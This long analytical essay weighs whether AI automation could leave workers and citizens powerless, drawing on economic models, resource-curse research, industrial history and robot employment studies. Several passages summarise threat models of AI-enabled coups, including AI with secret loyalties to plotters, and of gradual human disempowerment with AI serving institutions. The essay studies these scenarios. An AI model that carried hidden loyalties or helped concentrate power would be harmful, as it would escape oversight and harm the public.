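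In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use the title phrase to mean the loss of any incentive to invest in people. They argue that this could happen even if some jobs survive because customers prefer a human being. Parents might still want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has no reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine suggest tracking the sources of government revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. If taxes on AI companies push other countries towards such figures, the curse is taking hold. The measure is crude, because the share from corporate taxes would also rise if a country raised them to pay for better schools.

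Drago and Laine illustrate the military part of the argument with an ancient example from a 2024 paper by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that it could arm only a small elite of charioteers, who dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm whole infantry armies, so power became less concentrated. Advanced military AI would resemble bronze if only a few people could obtain it, though cheap drones might be more like iron.

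A small group could seize power before machines had replaced everyone. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider what could happen once AI surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and cyberattack. Forethought, the research group behind the report, says the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. They might build an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or keep the most powerful systems for their own use.

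Conspirators have always had to trust other people. If a coup needs 300 participants, and each has a 1 per cent chance of informing on the rest, the plot has about a 5 per cent chance of staying secret (0.99³⁰⁰). With ten participants and machines doing everything else, the chance is about 90 per cent. Such a coup could succeed while most people still had jobs, as long as the plotters no longer needed soldiers.

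### What happens to wages

The economic premise is that owners will be able to do without most people's work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models this mathematically, and its results are more favorable for workers' pay than for their power.

Restrepo assumes that the supply of computing power, or "compute", will grow without limit, and that with enough of it, computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work. This includes physical work, because computers can control machines, and even therapy, where he thinks a tireless AI with enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. He also assumes competitive markets, in which workers earn what their work adds to output.

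He then distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. Only bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Machines eventually take on all of it, though people may still do some alongside them, and some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

A worker's labor is then worth as much as the compute it saves. Suppose replicating a nurse's work takes 50 units of compute, each of which could produce $1,000 of output a year elsewhere. An employer will pay a nurse up to $50,000 a year and will use the machine if the wage is any higher. People in supplementary jobs that nobody has automated earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable.

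In the simplest case, where machines do some of every kind of work, total output is *A*(*Q* + *H*). *Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replicate everyone's work, and *A* is what one unit of compute produces. Wages come to *AH*, so labour's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). If *A* is 1 and *H* is 100, the shares work out as follows:

| Compute (*Q*) | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
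|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Labour's share of income tends to zero even though wages never fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all the world's computers can now perform about 10²¹, and that they might eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

He also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If workers could produce more by moving to a zone without AI and working in the old way, they would already be doing so in an efficient economy. But the result covers only the total, so some people could lose heavily while others gained. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, whereas a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo thinks AI would help to expand the supply of both, and that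 wages and rents together would still rise, but people who own no land would receive none of the rent. Drago and Laine draw on work by Matthew Barnett, who thinks competition for such resources could push wages below what people need to live.

Strikes lose their force in Restrepo's automated economy, whatever happens to wages. Today a stoppage in bottleneck work holds up everything that depends on it, but in his model a strike removes only what the strikers produce. If every worker in the last row of the table stopped work, output would fall by 1 per cent and the owners would save the same amount in wages, so they would lose nothing. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working now, the economy would collapse, whereas in the world he describes "we would not be missed". He suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, but his model leaves out politics,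 so it can't show who could bring about either.

### States that live on oil

No state yet gets most of its revenue from AI, so Kulveit and colleagues, and Drago and Laine, look instead at "rentier states", which get their revenue largely from oil or other resources and depend less on taxing their citizens' work. According to the theory of the resource curse, such governments have little reason to educate their people or share power with them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, even claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

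Oman is a bad example of resource wealth leading a state to neglect its people. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with resource incomes of slightly more than $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

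Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. Omanis won better public services because they could endanger their government, even though it had little need of their taxes. Drago and Laine answer that rulers can take such concessions back, and that surveillance and armed drones would make the threat empty. If so, the argument that full automation leaves people powerless depends mainly on automating force, because people replaced only in factories could still threaten revolt.

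The statistical evidence is also disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past, so that lasting differences between countries would not distort the results. They found no general resource curse, and concluded that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on resources had either benefited or been unaffected.

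In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Only a few countries produced much oil before the 1940s, and until the 1970s a handful of international companies kept most of the profits. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it, or five times the rate when Andersen and Ross counted only larger producers as oil states. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had looked for progress within resource-rich countries without noticing that other countries had progressed much further.

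Andersen and Ross make the stronger argument. They found that oil began to hold back democracy only when governments captured the revenue, which fits the mechanism behind the intelligence curse. This finding also suggests that the effect of AI will depend on whether governments or companies collect the income from it.

But their evidence concerns autocracies that did not become democratic, not democracies that failed. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those already fairly democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway is a mild test of whether democracy survives oil wealth, though, because about 70 per cent of its government's revenue comes from other sources.

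Oil states also need people to guard the wells and run the ministries, while AI might do both. Because oil can run out, their rulers have some reason to develop other industries and the skills these require, but Drago and Laine expect no such limit with AI.

### Whether rights can outlast usefulness

People might keep their rights after governments stop needing their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could direct the gains from automation to those who lose their jobs. Retired people supply little labour and few soldiers, yet elected governments hesitate to cut their pensions, although those governments still need the retirees' children to work and serve as soldiers.

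In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson bases his argument more on ownership. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to their owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages heavily. But because relatively few people own much capital, he expects economic power to become far more concentrated.

In an online exchange, *Also very rough response*, Kulveit replied that property and redistribution both depend on the state. Another participant added that a worker who loses his savings can still earn money, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Redistribution also gives the state new power over its citizens, because the state can threaten to stop the payments.

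People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Kulveit pointed out that Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, although the king has no say over it. A critic in the same exchange objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way after seeing what had happened to others. This history supports the pessimists more than the critic seems to have intended. Parliament's rights became real because people could fight for them, and if AI takes away that ability, voting could become a formality.

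Rivalry among the powerful might protect everyone else. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier can help a faction seize power. Rival leaders may also seek popular support, but only while that support is useful to them. But competition has dangers too. Drago and Laine think a country that taxes AI to pay everyone an income could fall behind one that doesn't, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments and companies to give AI more authority for fear of losing to those that already have. Davidson thinks the leading countries and companies are few enough to agree on limits. That may be true, but rulers who can make such agreements need the public even less.

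People could also act before they lose their leverage. Davidson argues that gradual change would give them time to understand and respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Voters or strikers might interrupt it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available means of correction fail.

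The order in which people lose their jobs could make early resistance harder, though not impossible. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and dismiss more senior people later, and people can't go on strike at a company that never hired them. In Restrepo's model, if automation advances in sudden jumps, people whose work machines can't yet do may earn large premiums while others' wages fall. Those best placed to resist would then have the least immediate reason to do so. Boggs saw overtime have a similar effect at Chrysler.

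### Where the power goes

Davidson thinks the most likely result, apart from a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people intended, is that a few owners and officials hold most of the power. AI would free these people from depending on everyone else, much as bronze freed the charioteers, but the agents would still be human.

Kulveit and colleagues think even presidents and executives could end up approving decisions that AI systems make. Kulveit expects these systems to serve institutions, such as a state or a corporation, rather than the people nominally in charge. Davidson asks why those people wouldn't notice this and change the systems' goals. He guesses that, if AI does what people intend, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than power becoming extremely concentrated.

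Technology would be an agent in the full sense only if AI systems came to act on aims of their own. If they just do what competition between firms and states rewards, the process is closer to Land's runaway capitalism, except that people might no longer be able to change its rules.

Neither outcome requires anyone to plan it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer that power had become concentrated in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). His remark supports the modest claim that technology can help change who rules without an organised class setting out to do so, but not the idea that technology inherits the workers' revolutionary role. Drago and Laine fear that when machines replace labour, those who hold capital will become a permanent aristocracy and no one else will be able to rise. Automation would then have replaced workers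 and probably changed who rules, but it would also have made the ownership of capital very hard to change.

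## What machines did to work from the steam age to the late twentieth century

Economists were already considering full automation two centuries ago. In 1819 David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind, adding a chapter on machinery to his *Principles* and writing in a letter that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do all its work. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suspect that the distress of the cotton weavers persuaded him, though no one has found direct proof. His earlier confidence probably came from spinning, where machines seemed to have done little lasting harm. That was roughly true in the cotton districts, but most hand spinners lived elsewhere.

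### The hand spinners

Around 1770, about 700,000 people in Britain, nearly all of them women, spun wool, cotton or flax by hand. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that they made up 8 per cent of the population. Spinning was probably the largest employment outside farming. One weaver could use the yarn of as many as ten spinners, according to the economic historian Joyce Burnette. Women fitted spinning around other jobs, and in some months it was the only paid work they could get.

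In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours. Samuel Crompton's mule cut this to about 2,000 hours in 1780, and by 1795 power-assisted mules needed only 300. Hand spinners could compete only by accepting lower pay. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, reports that rates in the Eastern Counties fell from 7d or 8d (old pence) a day to 4d over forty years. Workers broke some spinning machines in the 1770s, decades before the Luddites, but factories took over the spinning of cotton, and then of wool and flax.

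Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider collected more than 200 written sources. The most useful are the writer Arthur Young's reports of his travels around England in about 1770 and the replies of 1,563 parishes to a Poor Law survey in 1834. Of these parishes, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent reported none. Schneider also compared the places that appear in both sources. Around 1770 women could find work in all of these places, and in more than 40 per cent of them women spun. By 1834 none reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

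The comparison is good evidence that women's work became scarcer, because it follows the same places over time. It is weaker evidence that machines were the only cause, since the population had also grown quickly, and parishes answering questions about poor relief had some reason to stress the lack of jobs. But several parishes named the loss of spinning without being asked about it. In 1851, less than 1 per cent of the population worked in factory jobs that the new machines had directly created, and more than half of those jobs went to men and boys. Schneider infers that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have needed other work, but nobody knows how many found it.

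The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought that growing trade had soon absorbed the people displaced by spinning machines. Cheap yarn created a great deal of work for weavers, and many former spinners became weavers. The two accounts are compatible if the new work was mostly in and around Lancashire while the lost work was spread across the country. A woman in Suffolk would not have benefited from a shortage of weavers near Manchester unless she could move there.

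### The handloom weavers

Weavers prospered at first. In the trade's best years, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so people kept joining, and they went on joining after pay began to fall. The employment figures for the British cotton industry that Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce show how long the trade took to disappear (all numbers are in thousands, and the totals are simple sums):

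| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108 | 60 | 168 |
| 1806 | 184 | 90 | 274 |
| 1820 | 240 | 126 | 366 |
| 1831 | 240 | 187 | 427 |
| 1839 | 135 | 259 | 394 |
| 1847 | 53 | 277 | 330 |
| 1862 | 3 | 452 | 455 |

Handloom weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830, while factory workers' pay was about the same in 1820 as in 1806, at a little over 120 pence. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income would buy 281 pounds of food in the years around 1800 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The committee was responding to weavers' petitions, so its witnesses may have exaggerated, but observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

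The dates suggest that the power loom was only part of the cause of the fall in handloom weavers' pay, although Acemoglu and Johnson blame it. Piece rates were already falling soon after 1800, when almost nobody used power looms. By 1820 pay had dropped by more than half, yet there were still only 14,150 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers. Overcrowding must have caused much of the drop, since another 56,000 people had entered the trade since 1806. Power looms then destroyed what was left of the trade. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver, and by 1833 Britain had about 100,000.

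After 1820 a weaver could have earned more in a factory, but few moved to one. Some would not give up control over their own hours. Most had little chance of a factory job, because cotton factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820 and their owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control.

Total employment in the industry fell by almost a quarter between 1831 and 1847, then recovered and passed its old peak by 1862. But a weaver who was thirty in 1831 would have been over sixty by then, and the new jobs were in factories, under an employer's discipline.

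### Engels' pause

Evidence on workers beyond these two ruined trades comes from *Engels' pause*, in which the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) compared wages with output across the whole British economy. Real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent from 1780 to 1840, while output per worker grew by 46 per cent. Allen named the gap after Friedrich Engels, who had described it in 1845. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

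In Allen's explanation, capital was scarce. New methods let each worker produce more, which affected the economy much as extra workers would have. The new methods required equipment, and the growing towns needed houses and roads. Employers couldn't easily make up for a shortage of capital by using more labour, so its owners could charge more for it. The rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to over 20, and labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about half. Owners saved part of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing. By the middle of the century, investment had caught up with what the new methods required, and wages began to rise with output.

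Allen estimates that in 1810 capital and labour were very poor substitutes for each other in the economy as a whole, even though machines were replacing people in textiles. If he is right, workers lost ground mainly because they depended on scarce capital, rather than because machines made them unnecessary, and more investment eventually helped them. Marx had expected progress to shift income from workers to capitalists, and it did, but Allen points out that the longest rise in real wages yet seen followed, rather than a socialist revolution.

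#### Disputes over the figures

The size of the pause depends heavily on how historians measure wages. The 12 per cent figure comes from Charles Feinstein. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, he found that the standard of living of an average working-class family improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s, after allowing for unemployment, family size and the costs of living in towns. Allen's own price index gives a wage rise of 18 per cent for 1780–1840. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put the rise at 35 per cent. Gregory Clark's estimate of 46.5 per cent would more or less close the gap between wages and output.

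Clark's result depends mostly on the price of food. He first assumed that workers spent 18.5 per cent of their budgets on bread and flour, partly because a political pamphlet of 1734 had given a very low figure. Surviving household budgets suggest about 30 per cent, and Clark later raised his estimate. Allen adds that even Clark's index shows a pause in wage growth, though a smaller one. Humphries and Weisdorf's research in *Unreal wages?* is harder to dismiss. They used payments to workers hired by the year, because historians who start from daily wages have to guess how many days people worked. They concluded that earlier estimates based on day wages were too low for the Industrial Revolution.

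Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, accepted Allen's wage figures but raised a more basic objection. Crafts first corrected the growth of output per worker to 39 per cent, then distinguished two measures of real wages: what workers can buy with their pay, and how much of their product employers must sell to cover it. Suppose that money wages and food prices both rise by 10 per cent while the price of cloth falls by half. Workers can buy no more food than before, but a cloth manufacturer has to sell 2.2 times as much cloth to pay for each hour of labour. Labour's share of income depends on the second measure, which Allen did not have the price data to calculate.

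Crafts, using newer data, found that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860. Profits gained at the expense of landowners' rents. Living standards still rose more slowly than output, especially after 1820, mainly because there was little growth to share. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year in the sixty years after 1770. Crafts concluded that this period is a poor historical example of machines sharply reducing labour's share.

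#### Disputes over the cause

The main rival explanation for the stagnation of wages is rapid population growth, to which *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025) attributes it. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries, population growth as fast as that of 1770–1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was a good result. When Allen ran his model without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared. But when he ran it without faster productivity growth, inequality did not rise either. After 1860 the population grew as fast as before, but wages rose because there was now enough capital. In Allen's model, then, the pause required both a growing population and new technology.

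Acemoglu and Johnson also point to politics. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law kept workers from bargaining together, so they could not claim a share of the gains even where output was rising. Their explanation also fits the later improvement, since wages grew as more men gained the vote and unions gained legal rights. But capital was also accumulating in those years, and the national figures alone can't separate its effect on wages from that of the political changes.

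### How labour-saving machines can create jobs

As with the envelopes, a labour-saving machine need not cut employment if it lowers the product's price and people buy enough more of it. The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, expresses this as *L* = *D*(*p*)/*A*, where *L* is the labour an industry employs, *D*(*p*) is the quantity people buy at price *p*, and *A* is output per worker. If firms compete, the price equals the wage divided by *A*, so a better machine that raises *A* also lowers the price.

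The effect on employment depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Suppose output per worker doubles while wages stay the same, so that labour per unit and the price both halve. With an elasticity of 1.5, people buy 2.83 times as much as before (2^1.5). Each unit takes half the labour, so employment rises by about 41 per cent (2.83 ÷ 2 = 1.41). With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy only 1.41 times as much (2^0.5), and employment falls by about 29 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, employment does not change.

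Bessen argues that elasticity tends to fall as a product becomes cheaper. When cloth is expensive, many people own one set of clothes, and a lower price lets them buy a second. Later they buy curtains. Eventually they have about as much cloth as they want, and a further price cut sells little more. His rough estimates for the United States follow this pattern:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Later elasticity |
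|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In American cotton textiles, output per worker increased nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth increased a hundredfold, so employment grew rapidly. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers at firms weaving cotton and synthetic cloth fell from more than 300,000 to 16,000, and steel employment fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Car industry employment peaked nearly a century after textile employment. Imports caused some of the job losses, particularly in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing since the 1950s to technology and changes in demand.

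His model matches these employment records closely, which is unsurprising because he estimated the demand curves from the history of the same industries. He also chose three industries that became very large. Hand spinning would have been a less encouraging example, since most of the women who did it lost their work even though demand for yarn grew enormously. The formula gives the total number of jobs in an industry, regardless of where they are or who gets them.

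It also assumes that people still do part of the work. If a machine does all of it, higher sales create no jobs in production. Bessen thinks complete automation has been rare. Of 271 occupations in the American census of 1950, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. Telegraph operators also disappeared, but because people stopped sending telegrams. This is useful evidence against the idea that machines usually abolish whole occupations. But an occupation can survive while most of the people in it are ruined. For example, a census that listed only "weavers" would not have shown the end of the handloom.

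### Losing tasks and gaining new ones

Bessen's formula covers one industry at a time, while *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) covers the whole economy. It treats production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In the simplest version, every task earns an equal part of national income, so labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. The average wage is labour's share multiplied by output per worker.

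Suppose that people do 60 of an economy's 100 tasks and output per worker is £100, which gives an average wage of £60. Machines then take over ten of those tasks, and labour's share of output falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The wage now rises only if output per worker grows by more than 20 per cent, to above £120. If output per worker grows by 10 per cent, the wage falls to £55, and if it grows by 30 per cent, the wage rises to £65. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces is therefore more likely to lower wages than one that makes production far more efficient, because it takes the same tasks but adds much less to output.

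New tasks can restore labour's share. If the economy keeps its 100 old tasks, adding 25 that only people can do brings the share back to 0.6, because people then do 75 tasks out of 125. This is more than the ten tasks they lost because the total also grows. If each new task replaces one of the machines' tasks, ten are enough.

Acemoglu and Johnson use this idea to explain why British workers did better after about 1850. Railways and heavy industry created kinds of work that had hardly existed before, and manufacturers began hiring more designers, repairers and clerks. Allen can explain the same recovery by the growth of capital. Crafts's figures fit neither account well, because they show no earlier fall in workers' share of income. Perhaps mechanisation was still confined to too few trades to affect the national figure.

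The evidence for the twentieth century is more direct. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) built a database of new US job titles and linked it to census records and patents. They found that most current employment is in specialities introduced since 1940. A forecast made in 1940 that considered only which existing jobs machines could take would therefore have missed most of the work people do now.

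A new job title can be an old job under a new name or a finer division of existing work, so the share of jobs in new specialities is not the share of tasks that are new. The people who filled these jobs were also not necessarily the ones whom machines had displaced. But *New Frontiers* found that new work appeared where inventions complemented what an occupation produced, and appeared more slowly where inventions automated its tasks, a pattern that relabelling alone would not obviously produce. It also found that automation has eroded the demand for labour more strongly over the last four decades, while the inventions that raise demand have not become more powerful. The supply of new work may therefore not keep up as well as it did in the middle of the twentieth century.

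### From farms to factories to services

The largest movement of workers was out of farming. Britain made this shift early, with only 36 per cent of its workforce in agriculture in 1801. Farming's share of workers fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to under 3 per cent in 1990 in the United States, and from nearly half in 1950 to about 7 per cent in 1990 in Japan.

People left farms for factories because of demand as well as machinery. Factories were saving labour at least as fast as farms were. According to Bessen, labour productivity in American wheat, corn and oats grew by 2.3 to 2.6 per cent a year in the second half of the nineteenth century, while in cotton textiles and steel it grew by about 3 per cent. Employment in textiles and steel still soared, because people who could afford enough food wanted far more cloth and steel but not much more food.

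Manufacturing's share of employment later fell too, from over a quarter in the United States in the mid-1960s to less than a fifth in 1990, and from about a third to about a fifth in Britain. In Japan it fell only from about 27 per cent in 1973 to 24 per cent. These countries used broadly the same machines, so the differences must be partly due to trade, national policy and what people bought.

Machines put the hand spinners out of work, but not workers as a whole. The number of Americans in work grew from under 30 million in 1900 to nearly 120 million in 1990, as the population grew and many more women took jobs, most of them eventually in services. The usual industrial week in rich countries shrank from about sixty hours in the late nineteenth century to about forty, so some of the labour that machines saved became free time, though most households still lived by selling their labour.

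The case for technology as the new revolutionary agent starts from the claim that machines are replacing labour. In this period, that claim is therefore true only of particular tasks, trades and places. Employers as a whole still needed workers, but by the 1980s they had less need for the kind Marx had counted on, gathered by the thousand in a mill or a car plant. Factory workers were becoming a smaller part of a working class that was still growing.

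## What robots and AI have done to employment since 1990

The number of industrial robots in the United States and western Europe rose fourfold between 1993 and 2007. Economists can study their effects because a trade body, the International Federation of Robotics, surveys suppliers every year. It counts only machines that run automatically, can be reprogrammed and can do several kinds of manual work, such as welding, painting and packing. Looms and conveyor belts don't qualify, so research based on the survey misses job cuts that factories make with other kinds of machines.

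### Measuring exposure to robots

The federation's figures cover countries and industries, not towns, so Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. Suppose carmakers across the country add 50 robots per thousand workers and shops add none. A town with 10 per cent of its workers in car plants and the rest in shops has an exposure of 5 robots per thousand workers (0.1 × 50), and a town with 1 per cent in car plants has an exposure of 0.5. They then tested whether employment fell further in areas with higher exposure.

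Something other than robots might have hurt the car towns, and a struggling industry might install robots to save itself. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted American robot use from robot adoption in the same industries in European countries that were ahead in robotics, because America's local troubles are unlikely to have caused adoption there. They also checked that the exposed areas had not been falling behind before 1990. Carmaking alone accounts for two-thirds of the variation in exposure, which is a weakness, though they got similar estimates for robots in other industries.

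In "Robots and Jobs", Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 US commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the employed share of an area's population by 0.39 percentage points relative to other areas, or about six jobs per robot. They assume that a robot does the work of three people. Many of the other lost jobs were in construction, shops and personal services, which lost customers as factory workers lost wages.

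Comparing places misses the effects they all share, such as cheaper cars, so it can't give a national total. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to account for these effects and estimated that each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs nationally, or about 400,000 jobs in total by 2007. They advise more caution about this figure than about their local estimate.

### Other countries, other results

In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries across 17 countries rather than places within one country. To predict which industries would adopt robots, they matched the jobs robots can do with occupation titles (Graetz 2015). They estimated that robots added 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. They found no significant effect on total hours worked, though low-skilled workers seem to have lost some hours.

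Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the American method to 402 German districts. They also found no effect on total employment. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 factory jobs, but local services gained about two, mostly in firms that sell to other businesses. Neither figure differs clearly from zero by their most cautious margins of error. They also note that manufacturers may have been contracting out more work. If a car company hands its cleaning to a contractor, a factory job becomes a service job even though the work is the same.

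Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, followed people in Chinese cities through four rounds of a household survey. People in cities more exposed to robots were less likely to have work, and those who kept their jobs made up for lower hourly pay by working longer hours. Older workers retired earlier. The study measured exposure in standard deviations, the typical spread between cities and years, so its results don't convert into jobs per robot.

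| Study | Comparison | Total employment | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | US areas, 1990–2007 | 3.3 fewer jobs per robot nationally | 0.42% lower for each extra robot per thousand workers |
| Graetz and Michaels | Industries in 17 countries, 1993–2007 | No significant change in hours | Higher |
| Dauth and colleagues | German districts, 1994–2014 | No significant change | No significant change on average |
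| Giuntella and colleagues | People in Chinese cities, 2010–16 | 7% lower for each standard deviation | Hourly pay 8% lower, yearly earnings unchanged |

Differences in method explain part of the disagreement. A comparison of towns includes the restaurant jobs lost when robots reduce employment in a car town, while a comparison of industries doesn't link those losses to robots. Method can't explain why the results for Germany and the United States differ, because Dauth and colleagues copied the American design.

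Institutions and markets are more likely reasons. German factory job losses were concentrated where unions were weaker. Dismissing people in Germany is expensive, and workers exposed to robots became more likely to stay at their original plant, often in better-paid work. The service jobs appeared mainly where carmakers had installed robots, and Germany exports many cars. If lower costs win German carmakers foreign orders, some of the job losses may occur in other countries.

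German plants mostly kept the workers they had but hired fewer young people, who started their careers in services or went to university instead. Workers who had to leave their plants lost a good deal of income and didn't easily recover it, which an average can hide.

Studies that pool the research find that robots have had small average effects on employment and pay. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. Workers*, combined 644 estimates from 33 studies and found almost no overall relationship between robots and employment, with worse results for the United States, manufacturing and middle-skilled occupations. *Robots and wages* (2025), which combines 2,468 estimates from 55 papers, puts the effect on pay close to zero. It also finds that negative results for the United States are more likely to be published, so the American literature may overstate the harm. However, an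 average across places as different as Germany and Michigan is a poor guide to the effects in Michigan alone.

### Firms that grow and rivals that shrink

Studies of individual firms often find better results for employment than studies of whole industries. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, found that Dutch firms with robots produced about 15 per cent more than similar firms without them and employed 4 per cent more people. However, firms cut employment when their competitors adopted robots.

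Research on France shows how the two results fit together. According to the World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?* (2020), hours worked rose by 10.9 per cent at firms that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. But a 20-point increase in robot use reduced employment across the industry by 3.2 per cent, because the adopters grew at their competitors' expense. *Robots and Work* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2025) found the same split among American plants between 2010 and 2022, with a 15 per cent gain for adopters and losses for the rest.

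A simple comparison of firms that buy robots with firms that don't can also exaggerate the gain in employment. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people. One buys robots and grows to 104, and the other loses customers and shrinks to 85. The first firm now employs 22 per cent more people than the second, although total employment has fallen from 200 to 189.

The Dutch study also followed 333,000 workers. Wages fell by 5.4 per cent for those whose tasks robots could do and rose by 3.4 per cent for others. Much of this difference came from the kinds of people the firms employed. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each worker's pay with their own past pay, the loss shrank to 1 per cent and the gain to 1.5 per cent. These changes are modest, but they give people in the same workplace different interests.

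### Why factory jobs disappeared

American factory employment fell by more than 3 million between 1990 and 2007, and robots account for only a small part of that. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 400,000 job losses to robots, but by their breakdown of the local losses, only about a third of these, or roughly 140,000, were in manufacturing. That is less than a twentieth of the fall in factory employment. They also calculated that Chinese imports reduced local employment about 2.5 times as much as robots did. Robots mattered more in Germany, which had many more of them. They explain 23 per cent of the decline in factory jobs there, according to Dauth, as cited by Giuntella and colleagues.

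The economic historian Aaron Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), proposed a third explanation, which is that output had slowed down. Because employment is output divided by output per worker, as in Bessen's formula, for small changes:

employment growth ≈ output growth − productivity growth

Benanav argued that since the 1970s, output growth in rich countries had fallen below productivity growth, so jobs disappeared even though productivity was growing more slowly than before. For example, if output grows by 6 per cent a year and productivity by 5, employment grows by 1 per cent. If output growth then falls to 1 per cent and productivity growth to 3, employment falls by 2 per cent a year. In Benanav's account, output slowed because as more countries learned to make the same goods, world markets filled up, profits fell and firms invested less. Displaced workers then took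 the kind of poor service jobs that *Endnotes* describes.

The evidence on productivity is a reason to doubt that robots have displaced workers on a mass scale. If a plant makes the same output with a tenth fewer people, its output per worker rises by 11 per cent, so mass displacement should produce fast productivity growth. Florian Schneider's *Do robots boost productivity?* (2025) combined more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and found at best a small boost, along with strong signs that journals had favoured positive results.

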